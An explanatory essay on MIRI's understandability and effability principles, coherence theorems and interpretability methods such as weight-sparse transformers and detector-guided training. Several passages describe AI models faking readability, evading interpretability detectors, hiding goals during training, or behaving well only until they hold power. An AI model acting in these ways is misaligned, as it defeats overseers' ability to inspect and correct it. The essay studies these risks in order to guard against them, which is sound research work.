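# The understandability principle: preferring AI designs whose thinking people can inspect

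## What does the understandability principle say?

The understandability principle is the rule of thumb that designers are more likely to succeed at aligning an AI system if they understand more of what happens inside it. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* (2015) described the field's problem as creating computer systems "such that running them is a good idea". Yudkowsky meant the word "alignment" to suggest pointing a rocket in a particular direction. He considered the pointing part of the engineering, just as keeping a bridge up is part of bridge engineering and not the subject of a separate theory of "bridge safety".

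Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. From about 2015 to 2017, he, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote at length about alignment on Arbital, a website whose makers hoped it would become the successor to Wikipedia. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* is a later selection from that writing. The project stopped in 2017, and in February 2025 the team behind the discussion site LessWrong moved Arbital's public pages there with MIRI's help, as the team announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

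According to Arbital's *Understandability principle*, the more designers understand "what the heck is going on inside" their AI, the better their chances of aligning it. Arbital's index of such principles, *Principles in AI alignment*, begins the sentence the same way but ends it with "the safer you are". The entry on understandability is fewer than two hundred words long. Rob Bensinger of MIRI last edited it on 7 March 2017, according to the copy at LessWrong's *Understandability principle*.

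These claims differ slightly. If engineers inspect a finished system and find that it pursues something they never intended, the discovery doesn't align the system, but it makes them safer because they can decline to run it.

In most engineering the principle hardly needs stating, because the designers chose every part and know what it is for. A neural network's behaviour, however, depends on a great many numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts automatically until the outputs are good. Nobody can tell what the network is doing by reading its weights. Yudkowsky gave an example in 2021, in comments on a draft by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, had plainly picked up a lot of medical knowledge from its training text, but nobody knew where in the model that knowledge was, or how to make the model apply it instead of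 some other pattern it had learned.

In the same exchange, Bensinger explained that he and Soares, then MIRI's executive director, preferred the word "understandability" to "transparency" because they did not want to sound as if they meant "normal ML transparency work" (ML is machine learning). Transparency is the degree to which people can see how a system reaches its outputs. Machine-learning researchers mostly pursue it through interpretability, which means studying the internals of a trained network to work out what it computes. The Arbital entry also covers choices that designers make before there is anything to study. MIRI did not always avoid the word "transparency", though. An outline that Yudkowsky drafted for Arbital includes it in a list of design principles. Bensinger's remark was about vocabulary and did not express a low opinion of interpretability. Yudkowsky mentioned in the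 2021 comments that he checked every year or two whether Chris Olah, a pioneer of that research, had all the resources he could use.

### The other principles

Arbital's contributors used "principle" to mean something they wanted "in a broad sense for the whole AI" that had already informed narrower proposals for particular parts. According to the index page, an idea should have informed more than one specific design, and more than one person should think it a good idea, before anyone calls it a principle. Until then, its author could post it as a "proposed principle". The worry was that people have many broad wishes about AI, and that the few that affect design would get lost among them.

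The index page lists three other principles beside understandability. One, the non-adversarial principle, is that nobody should build a computation that tries to hurt people and then try to stop it. If an AI has an off-switch, the designer should first ask how to make an AI that wants the switch to exist, and later how to guard the switch. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares such safeguards to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which is there even though no one plans for the core to melt down.

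The minimality principle concerns the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason across most domains as people do. Its builders should have it do as little as will prevent a later, unaligned AGI from destroying the world, and they should count the danger of its thinking as well as its actions. Searching for strategies across every possible domain is one dangerous kind of thinking. In LessWrong's *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky suggested that a design might confine routine searches to one domain, make wider searches rare and visible to the programmers, and have operators check the results before the system proceeds. Programmers would already need a fair amount of understanding to do this, because they can ration a type of thought only if they can recognise it when it happens.

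Another principle in the group, separation from hyperexistential risk, is to stay far away from any AI design that could produce an outcome worse than everyone's death. Suppose an AGI contains an exact description of everything people value, in the form of a utility function V (a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them). A single sign error could make the system maximise −V instead of V, and so seek out whatever people would find most terrible. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* on LessWrong, Yudkowsky proposed that an early AGI should never contain a complete description of human values, so that no small error could direct it towards the worst outcomes.

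The entry names two design goals that the understandability principle helps to motivate. One is passive transparency, a form of openness to inspection. The other is explicitly represented preferences, so that a programmer can find the AI's goals written down and doesn't have to guess them from its behaviour. At the extreme, explicit preferences would mean a full and legible statement of what people care about, which Yudkowsky warned against putting in an early AGI. A designer can follow both the understandability principle and Yudkowsky's warning by giving the system a narrow task and stating that task explicitly. Still, a preference for readable designs can conflict with other things the same people wanted.

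### Is it an applause light?

The entry cautions that the principle in its broadest sense "may verge on being an applause light", meaning a phrase that works like the sign telling a studio audience when to clap. The term comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Applause Lights*, which begins with a speaker at the 2007 Singularity Summit who used "democratic" this way. The speaker called for "democratic" development of AI but, when Yudkowsky asked, did not know how the different interest groups would settle their conflicts under this arrangement.

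Yudkowsky's quick test for applause lights is to reverse the sentence. If the reversal sounds absurd, the original probably conveyed nothing new. The understandability principle does badly on this test. Its reversal would be that people are more likely to align an AI the less they understand it, and it is hard to imagine anyone proposing that. But Yudkowsky accepted that an uninformative sentence can be legitimate, for example to introduce a topic or emphasise a concrete proposal. He considered it a probable applause light only "if no specifics follow".

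The entry specifically calls for explicitly represented preferences, a real constraint that a language model like GPT-3 does not meet. But it then extends the principle to "pretty much every aspect of the AI design" where somebody thinks they understand how a part works, and the extended principle excludes nothing.

The broad version commits people to little, because someone can sincerely agree with the Arbital sentence without changing what they build. For example, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that many of the dangers people see in generative AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity", and that developers could deal with them far more easily if they could see how the models work. Anthropic funds interpretability research, but it also trains and sells large neural networks, the kind of system Amodei described as opaque.

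*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on alignment, gives a version of the principle that is much easier to dispute. It argues that anyone who wants to align a model by choosing its training data needs a deep understanding of how data shapes the structure inside the model, and of how that structure determines what the model does in new situations. Plenty of engineers might reasonably disagree, thinking that they can choose good data, test the finished model thoroughly, and leave the theory of what happens in between to others. Yudkowsky's narrower effability principle, which is about insight into the deep structure of an AI's thinking, is also open to reasonable disagreement, and the entry itself describes it as more controversial.

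### Who disputes it?

The entry also says that its writers knew of no one who had argued against understanding at least some parts of an AI's thinking, except people who rejected either the orthogonality thesis or the fragility of value.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents could exist with any kind of goal. Suppose that aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip that people made. People would have no conceptual difficulty planning how to make more. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could therefore reason about them just as well without being paid. The weak form of the thesis is only that such an agent exists somewhere among the possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* presents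 this as a claim about which designs are possible and leaves open which of them people will build. The thesis matters in practice because builders can fail to make a nice AI, and the AI will not then become nice on its own.

The fragility of value is the claim that a nearly right goal may be worth almost nothing. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) compares it to a phone number. Dialing nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach someone who is 90% similar to the right person. Boredom is the standard example. A mind with nearly all human values but much less aversion to repetition might spend its resources replaying one excellent experience, with tiny variations, for as long as it could.

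The entry's full phrase is the fragility of "cosmopolitan" value. The adjective is meant to answer the objection that only a provincial person would demand a human-like future, and that a galaxy of strange beings with strange aims would be fine. Yudkowsky replied in the essay *Value is Fragile* that the pleasure people take in strange and varied minds is itself a human value. A paperclip maximiser doesn't share that value, so it would not produce such a galaxy.

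It is easy to see why the entry connects these two theses to understanding. If greater intelligence does not reliably bring good goals, and roughly right goals are not good enough, then designers have to specify the goals precisely. A designer who cannot see which goals the system ended up with is guessing. *You Are What You Eat* describes one way the guess could be wrong. Learning can in some cases favour a simpler, less accurate model over a complex and accurate one, so a system that learns human values from data might settle on a simple and dangerous substitute.

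However, the claim seems too strong as a description of every possible critic. The entry wrongly equates rejecting one of the theses with rejecting deliberate design efforts in general. *But exactly how complex and fragile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses confusion about the usual argument that small errors in specifying value ruin most futures. Someone with those doubts could still think that the goals have to be roughly right, and that it would help to check whether they are.

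A critic could also accept both theses and still dispute the principle. In LessWrong's *Effability principle*, Yudkowsky conceded that a sufficiently paranoid team might succeed with a big trained system without knowing where its preferences were, by relying on monitoring, tripwires and very modest ambitions, though he did not recommend trying. A critic might also believe that useful understanding will come too late to affect the outcome. Someone who thinks AI threatens human survival could even argue against safety measures in general, because if a precaution keeps a flawed system in use for longer, the system may be far more powerful when it fails.

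The entry's claim avoids most of these objections because it is about understanding "at least some parts" of the AI's thinking, which all of these critics can accept. They doubt that understanding should take priority over other things, and "at least some parts" does not specify how much priority it should get.

### All else equal, or even at a cost

The principle can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that, all else equal, a design people understand is better than one they don't. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it settles no decision because all else is seldom equal in practice. The stronger reading is that designers should prefer the design they understand even if it is slower to build, more expensive or less capable. Reasonable people can reject this policy. Yudkowsky's complaint about the 2007 speaker applies here too. Preferring understandable designs means little without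 specifying what designers would give up for them, just as calling a plan democratic meant little without specifying how it would resolve conflicts.

By 2013, writers at MIRI expected a careful AI project to need a lot of extra work, partly because the whole AI, and not only its goals, would have to meet "a higher standard of cleanness". They recognized that a rival might hack together something much sloppier and finish first. They kept the standard and insisted that the careful project have some advantage over its competitors, such as the smartest researchers, and leave nothing to chance.

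Here is a hypothetical example, with made-up numbers, of what happens when the advantage is missing. A team is racing a careless rival, and whoever finishes first determines the outcome. The team can choose a readable design, which turns out aligned 80% of the time, or an opaque one, which turns out aligned 60% of the time. The opaque design is quick to build, and the team is certain to finish first with it. The readable design is slow, so the rival finishes first with probability q, and the rival's system turns out aligned only 40% of the time.

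With the opaque design the chance of a good outcome is 0.6. With the readable design it is

0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.8 − 0.4q.

The readable design is better when 0.8 − 0.4q is greater than 0.6, that is, when q is below 50%. If q is 30%, the readable design gives a 68% chance of a good outcome and is worth the delay. If q is 70%, it gives a 52% chance, and the design the team does not understand is the better choice.

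In this example, Arbital's wording about succeeding at alignment holds for any value of q, because the team is more likely to align the AI it builds if it chooses the readable design. The other wording, which ends "the safer you are", is false when q is above 50%.

The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. The readable design is the better choice when q is less than (r − o) / (r − c), where r, o and c are the chances of alignment for the readable design, the opaque design and the rival. If the rival's chance of alignment is only 10%, the threshold drops from 50% to about 29%, because losing the race is then much worse. If readability adds only five percentage points, so that the opaque design's chance is 75%, the threshold is 12.5%. The example also favors the opaque design by assuming that it can never lose the race. With the original chances of alignment, if the rival has a 20%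 chance of beating the opaque design too, the threshold rises to 60%.

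## Is it an AI's inner structure or its behaviour that people most need to understand?

Yudkowsky's effability principle is that the more insight designers have into the deep structure of an AI's thinking, the more likely they are to align it. This is narrower than the understandability principle because it concerns general ideas, such as how knowing something differs from wanting something. Engineers who found out where GPT-3 stores its medical knowledge would understand GPT-3 better, but they could do that without any such general idea.

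The argument on LessWrong's *Effability principle*, which Yudkowsky last edited in February 2017, rests on one example, the idea of expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility has a number for how much it likes each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each action it could take. It multiplies the two, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total:

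EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome).

In the formula, U can stay fixed while P changes, so an agent can keep the same goals and still behave differently when the world changes. The formula is so familiar that few people would now call it an insight, so Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine building an AI without it. The builder would notice that a capable agent has to adapt its behaviour to a changing world, and might wrongly conclude that all of its goals have to be open to change too. An AI with fixed goals would then sound like a machine that repeats the same motions forever, too stupid to do much good or harm. Yudkowsky had met this argument many times.

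### Cheese and chess

Suppose an agent wants some cheese on a high shelf, and getting it is worth 1 to the agent and not getting it is worth 0. (The example is adapted from Yudkowsky, with invented numbers.) The agent thinks jumping will work with probability 0.8 and climbing with probability 0.5. These are also the expected utilities of the two options, so it jumps. After several failed jumps, it lowers its estimate for jumping to 0.1 and climbs instead, though the cheese is still worth 1 to it.

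Someone who watched this without separating beliefs from preferences might decide that the agent used to like jumping and now likes climbing. That explanation fits everything the agent has done so far, but it would lead the observer to expect more climbing even if somebody lowered the shelf while the agent watched. That prediction would be wrong, because an agent that wants cheese will go back to jumping once it sees that the shelf is lower.

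An agent with fixed preferences can still be curious. An agent that wants only paperclips has a good reason to study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips.

In Yudkowsky's chess example, a designer asks for an AI with a known, stable preference for winning and more accurate beliefs than any human's about which moves lead to wins. Nobody could reliably predict this machine's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but people could predict that it will win. The designer can therefore know what the machine is aiming at without following its thinking move by move, even as it gets better at chess.

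Chess is an unusually easy case, though. A programmer can define checkmate in a few lines of code, and nothing a program does on the board can hurt anyone. Most of what people want from an AI is much harder to define. People can also know that an agent has beliefs and preferences without knowing where to find them in a trained network.

Yudkowsky went further, suggesting that there may be more ideas like expected utility still to be discovered, and that without them alignment might be far harder or even doomed. This is a guess from one example, and he admitted that the principle was as much a hope as a statement.

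### Must an advanced AI maximise expected utility?

Expected utility helps people understand advanced AIs only if those AIs are at least roughly like the agents in the formula. Yudkowsky expected they would be because of a family of results called coherence theorems.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* introduces these theorems with an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. The traveller always prefers another city to the current one, so they keep taking taxis. At $50 a ride, they spend $150 each time they return to the city where they started. The traveller is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy is better in a way the traveller cares about and worse in none.

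The general claim is that any agent whose choices don't fit expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies somewhere. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky wrote that many different theorems point to this same structure. He inferred that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably end up with something like a utility function whether or not anyone writes one in, and that writing one in deliberately is wiser than having one in the system without knowing what it contains.

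In the February 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, objected that no theorem establishes the general claim. Thornley, then on a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, compared the claim with the results that people usually cite.

The best-known result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. As *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) explains, it proves that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain assumptions, expected utility can represent them. It doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

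Thornley attacked the assumption that agents have complete preferences. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A tiny bonus always breaks exact indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But a person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with a dollar. Thornley called this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap is not an expected-utility maximiser.

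The standard argument against gaps in an agent's preferences is that they lose the agent money. Suppose the agent turns down the egg and takes the album, which its preferences allow. Someone then offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, and its preferences allow that too. If it accepts, it has the egg minus a dollar when it could have had the egg without losing the dollar.

Thornley answered that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. One commenter pointed out that the policy would be silly after an unlucky gamble.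 An agent that turned down the egg for a gamble and lost would have to refuse the egg minus a dollar, even if it liked that better than what the gamble had left it with. Thornley agreed and restricted the policy to cases in which the agent has not learned the result of a gamble between turning down the first option and making the later choice.

Another commenter replied that completeness matters less than Thornley thought, because decision theory is about what agents do. An agent that remembers its past choices and stays consistent with them will look more and more like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but thought it could take a very long time or never happen.

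Some defenders of coherence arguments don't rely on the strong claim that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that they push AI systems towards being goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also rejects the strong claim, and finds only some pressure towards coherence in an AI that is already somewhat goal-directed. The strength of that pressure depends on the drawbacks of coherence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites the philosopher Adam Bales's argument that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can have large drawbacks and limited benefits.

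The same paper argues that coherence alone reveals little about an AI's goals. In an example from Thornley's exchange with the commenters, an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting its money, like the traveller in the taxi, if it cares about flavours, but it is getting exactly what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades. Nobody can tell from the theorems which of these it cares about.

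Thornley seems to be right that the theorems don't prove what people said they proved. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that an AI will end up with a utility function whether or not anyone builds one in. It weakens the distinction between beliefs and preferences much less. An agent with gaps in its preferences can often be thought of as having several utility functions, and as preferring one option to another only when all of them agree. Such an agent still changes its beliefs while its preferences stay the same.

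The dispute even gives the effability principle some support. Yudkowsky had written that anyone who wants an AI without a stable utility function needs to know which theorems they are defying. Thornley worked out which assumption to drop, then proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build agents that let people shut them down. If that works, it will be the kind of missing idea Yudkowsky had in mind.

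### Checking the behaviour instead

According to Yudkowsky, the main rival to the effability principle is the supervisability principle. Its supporters want designers to focus on an AI's behaviour, because behaviour is the only thing about an AI that people can train by comparing it directly with something already aligned, namely human behaviour. For example, if an AI drafts a reply to a patient, a doctor can write one too, and the designers can compare them. Nobody has a known good example of an AI's internal preferences to compare with those found inside a network.

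Paul Christiano, another main contributor to Arbital, held a view close to this. The Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, which profiled him while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, reports that he believed researchers must learn to measure how well machines do what humans want, even after the machines surpass human intelligence. According to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, he is also the main source of the idea of process-based supervision, which means training an AI on people's judgements of how it does a task rather than on the result.

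The comparison with humans stops working when it matters most, because a doctor can't write the reply that a much better doctor would have written. In 2022 Christiano described a way around this, in which a second AI helps people evaluate the first AI's plans. The two would share one underlying model, so whatever the planner learned would in principle be available to the evaluator. He was working on the cases where this fails because the planner uses something that the evaluator doesn't report when people ask.

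Human behaviour is also a less reliable standard than it sounds. Developers commonly collect preference data by showing people two answers and making them pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises this practice because it doesn't let people say they can't compare the two. Someone with such a preferential gap has to choose anyway, and can look erratic despite being reasonable. An AI trained to match those choices would be matching noise, and its designers could hardly discover this by comparing its behaviour with the same choices.

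A different problem, which Nate Soares raised in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), is that an AI's good behaviour in the laboratory doesn't show what it will do once it has real power. He compared the AI to Bob, a candidate for dictator of a country who is first tried out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so the trial doesn't show what he will do once he commands the army. Soares thought that a good enough theory of the AI's thinking could help to predict this. He added that the theory would itself be new, and would have to be right the first time it counted.

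Yudkowsky wrote that supporters of the two principles all want to understand certain facts about the AI as well as possible, but disagree about which facts the design should make clearest. In practice people can work on both. ARC, the research organisation that Christiano was running in 2022, wants to be able to describe the algorithms inside a model while it trains. It also needs what it calls "something to align to", a precise rule for scoring the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. Researchers need the rule to know which algorithms to reward, and they need to read the algorithms to tell whether an output looked good for the right reasons.

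### Agent Foundations

MIRI pursued its Agent Foundations research in large part to find more ideas like expected utility. This was theoretical work on questions such as how an ideal agent would make decisions, or how it could reason about mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. It mostly didn't involve experiments on existing AI systems.

Yudkowsky thought such work had to start early because much of it might be serial, with each idea depending on the one before. For example, nobody could have come up with expected utility before the concept of probability. Suppose a theory needs ten ideas and each takes a year. Ten teams could finish in one year if the ideas were independent, but if each idea builds on the last, the theory takes ten years however many teams there are. Shallower alignment work takes less serial time, so a late start does less harm and extra money can make up for more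 of the lost time.

This argument is a reason to start some work before other work, but it doesn't show that the ideas exist or that ten years is enough. By 2023 Soares no longer believed that people could finish the alignment work before AI became dangerously capable, unless there were some uncharacteristically impressive theoretical successes. By June 2024 MIRI had turned mainly to policy and public communication, and that month its Agent Foundations team left to continue as independent researchers.

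The programme's supporters had always worried about running out of time, so its end at MIRI is weak evidence against effability itself. It is stronger evidence against relying on this kind of theory being finished in time.

### Does understanding an AI also make it more capable?

Soares expected that anyone who saw in detail how a large language model computes its answers would be both fascinated and horrified, because the inside would be a mess of hacks and coincidences. In his view, researchers would have to untangle that mess to aim the AI properly. But the mess would also make the AI inefficient and prone to error, and its parts would sometimes work against each other, so untangling it would also make the AI better at reaching true conclusions and noticing opportunities.

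Soares also guessed that the gains in capability would come first, since it is easier to see that part of a system is doing something dumb than that the whole is pursuing the wrong goal. Whenever alignment researchers learned something, others nearby could use only the part that made AI more powerful. He allowed an exception for an AI that was already fixing its own flaws, since people might find little left to improve, but he expected that by then it would be too late.

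Soares still thought understanding would help, and he considered humanity's chances of aligning smarter-than-human AI "quite dim" without a science of how artificial minds work. He worried about the order in which things happen, and how much that matters depends on what other people do with the insight.

The race from the previous section can show this, again with made-up numbers. A careful team is 70% likely to finish before a careless rival. Its AI will be aligned with probability 60%, and the rival's with probability 40%, so the chance of a good outcome is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. The team then has an insight that raises its own figure to 80%. If it keeps the insight private, the chance of a good outcome rises to 68%. If the insight leaks and the rival uses it only to go faster, the team will finish first with some lower probability p, and the chance of a good outcome is

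0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.4p.

This is above 54% only if p is above 35%. Below that, everyone would have been better off if the team had never had the idea, even though the team is still more likely to align whatever it builds. But if the rival also uses the alignment half of the insight, and its own figure rises to 60%, the chance of a good outcome is at least 60% whatever p is. Even with the leak, everyone is then better off than if the insight had never existed. Soares's pessimism therefore depends on careless builders using the insight to make their AI more capable but not to align it.

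One commenter on Soares's essay doubted that the two halves can be separated so neatly, and gave the Wright brothers as an example. The brothers worked on steering and flight together. They built better and better gliders, collected their own data when the published figures turned out to be wrong, and solved the control problem once they had a glider good enough to practise on. If AI is similar, some of the understanding Soares wanted will only come from building more capable systems. The comparison is less comforting if a single AI failure could be fatal for everyone, because the brothers could crash a glider and try again.

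The objection therefore doesn't refute the effability principle as it applies to whoever builds the AI, but it gives people a reason to be careful about who else gets the insight. Soares suggested that if the world ever managed to halt AI progress, regulators should license a team to build something more capable only when the team fully understood its current system and could justify the next step. A team might show this understanding by hand-writing small programs that do what only trained networks could do before, or by predicting strange failures before anyone had observed them.

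But he didn't think regulators could judge such claims alone. They would need some consensus among several teams with proven ability and competing theories. If a team kept its insight entirely secret, others couldn't copy it, but regulators would have nobody else to ask whether it was right.

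## Can an AI be built so that people can follow its thinking?

Soares wanted regulators to require teams to prove that they understand their AI, which is easier if they built it to be understood. The 2021 post *Transparency Trichotomy* discusses three ways of making a model transparent that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had distinguished earlier. Designers can choose an architecture that people can read, reward readability during training, or train the model however they like and study it afterwards. The post assesses each method by whether it still works on bigger models, how easily a model could come to look readable without being so ("gameability"), and how much people would learn.

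### Readable architectures

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Anyone can trace how a tree with five variables reaches its answer, but a tree with five million is too large to follow. *Transparency Trichotomy* judged that no transparent architecture of the time could compete with opaque neural networks.

Some systems, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, are partly readable. MuZero uses neural networks to guide a search through possible moves, and people can follow some of that search. One of the networks is called the "value net" because the designers wanted it to estimate how good a position is, but nothing about the training guarantees that it computes only that. The post suggested that, in the worst case, this network could contain a system with goals of its own that behaves well only during training.

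Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit shows that a machine of a kind labeled readable can still be hard to understand. Electronic circuits are among the most readable machines, because a diagram shows what connects to what. But Thompson used an evolutionary process to design one, and the resulting circuit did not work without a logic gate that was connected to nothing. The circuit depended on physical interactions between components that no diagram showed.

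Training and evolution both search for whatever performs best, so the best-performing model with a given architecture has to be readable, not just a typical one. The post expressed doubt that any architecture could give people a solid understanding of the resulting model without a large loss of capability.

### Training a model to be readable

Designers can also add a penalty for being hard to read, so that the training process minimises

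L = L(task) + λR,

where L(task) measures how badly the model does its job, R measures how unreadable it is, and λ sets how much performance the designers will give up for readability. *Transparency Trichotomy* expected this to work on models of any size as long as R is cheap to compute.

The difficulty is choosing R. The training process needs a formula it can use to work out which small changes to the weights would help, and nobody has such a formula for "people understand this". Designers have to use a stand-in, and training will then find models that do well on the stand-in, even if people can't understand them. One earlier method, tree regularization, rewarded networks that a small decision tree could imitate, but according to the post it did not make them more interpretable. The post describes a deceptive model that has worked out what R is as a greater worry than the training process,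 which isn't trying to fool anyone. It also predicts that any workable R would be so simple that it could confirm only simple properties.

One commenter thought all three routes had the same problem: nobody knows what "understanding a model" must include to rule out bad behaviour. Researchers might correctly identify what many small parts of a network do and still not notice that the parts together carry out a search. The post's author largely agreed and admitted to having made almost no progress on this harder question.

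### Passive and active transparency

Arbital's entry called for passive transparency but didn't define it. The term came up again in 2021, when readers commenting on the published exchange between Cotra and the MIRI researchers were looking for a word for what Cotra wanted. To them, "transparency" suggested examining a network with a magnifying glass, whereas she wanted a GPT-3 that would apply its medical knowledge when asked and be frank about what it was doing.

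One commenter replied that there would be "a massive and important distinction" between passive and active transparency. Passive transparency seems to mean what people can see in a system without its help, and active transparency the system's own openness. The commenter called the active kind "much more shaky" and thought it could conceal a fatal problem. The commenter regretted that the passive kind was the cruder technology, since it had far fewer ways to go wrong. The worry about active transparency makes sense, because a frank AI and an AI that is good at faking frankness would give the same answers.

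Hubinger drew the line differently. He guessed that readable architectures would mostly count as passive, and that inspection and training for readability would mostly count as active. If every model that training could produce is readable, it doesn't matter which one it produces. Otherwise, designers need an argument about the path training takes, for example one showing that their tools will catch a problem in the current model before a later version learns to hide it. Hubinger thought designers would probably need such an argument anyway, though he agreed it would be nice to do without one.

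### Do readable designs lose?

The main objection to readable designs is that they perform worse. An earlier MIRI analysis, introduced in *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, noted that many of AI's most useful methods are among the least transparent. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a reason to expect this to continue. His "bitter lesson" from the history of AI is that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of the problem. By that reasoning, a design that forces a model to think in steps people recognise seems likely to perform worse than a more general method.

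Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disagrees that opaque models are always more accurate. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview with Scallan (2026), she described using machine learning to help maintain New York's power grid. The data was messy and included cable records from the 1880s. Her opaque model recommended repairs that made no sense. She switched to very simple models and showed them to the power engineers, who found mistakes in both the models and the data. The simple models then became much more accurate than the opaque ones had been.

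Rudin and her collaborators have since proved, under general conditions, that simple models do as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Suppose two borrowers have identical records and only one repays the loan. No model can use the records to tell them apart, and a more complicated model has more capacity to memorise chance patterns. With such noisy data, many models fit about equally well, and often some of them are simple. Rudin calls this collection of models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. She makes this argument for loan decisions, predictions of criminal risk and many healthcare problems.

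Writing software is a different kind of task because questions such as whether a program needs another closing bracket are complicated but not noisy. Rudin's proofs therefore give no reason to think that a short list of rules could do the work of a large language model. In the power grid example, the readable model was more accurate because people could correct it, so the example is still useful for the understandability principle.

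### Language models with most of the connections removed

OpenAI tried to build a more readable language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the same type of network as GPT-3, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A zero weight is effectively a missing connection, so each neuron had only a few connections for researchers to trace.

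The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they deleted as much of the network as they could while it still performed well, and called what remained a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary "dense" networks that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early layer detects the opening mark and records its type, and a later layer finds that mark and copies the type.

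Another circuit measures how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a strange failure is one of the ways Soares thought a team could prove its understanding.

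Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. A model that normally takes a month to train would take 8 to 83 years on the same computers. The researchers had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. They also spent about a day explaining each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

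Even in these models, some concepts remained spread over several neurons that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks. Removing connections makes a readable model more likely, but it doesn't meet Hubinger's standard that every possible result of training should be readable. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights, far more than in dense models.

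Gao and colleagues hope to make sparse models about as capable as GPT-3 and learn from them what to look for in larger ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, along with a way to translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. If this works for behaviour like deception, a company could keep its efficient dense model and use the sparse one to partly understand it.

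### Steering what a model learns

The company Goodfire wants to keep ordinary networks but change how people train them, which its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls "intentional design". For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in the voice of a pirate gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire uses interpretability tools to split each change to the model into labelled parts, so that a trainer could keep the maths and leave out the pirate voice. Goodfire reports that some algorithms can do this, though simply deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns the voice another way.

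Nobody writes the network by hand in this approach. Goodfire argues that it therefore follows Sutton's lesson, because it puts more computation into the general method that already trains networks instead of replacing that method with human rules.

But the approach faces the gaming problem that *Transparency Trichotomy* described. If trainers punish a model whenever a detector finds something bad inside it, the model may learn to evade the detector. Goodfire acknowledges that naive versions have this problem. To reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), it ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model, which training could not alter. It reports that this worked through billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of training, and that the detector could still find hallucinations in the trained model. This is good evidence that such training doesn't always ruin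 the detector, but much weaker evidence about a model that is actively trying to deceive people. Goodfire also describes the behaviours it can shape so far as relatively simple.

A developer who has used a tool to train a model can no longer treat the same tool as an independent check of that model. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another.

### Writing the algorithms directly

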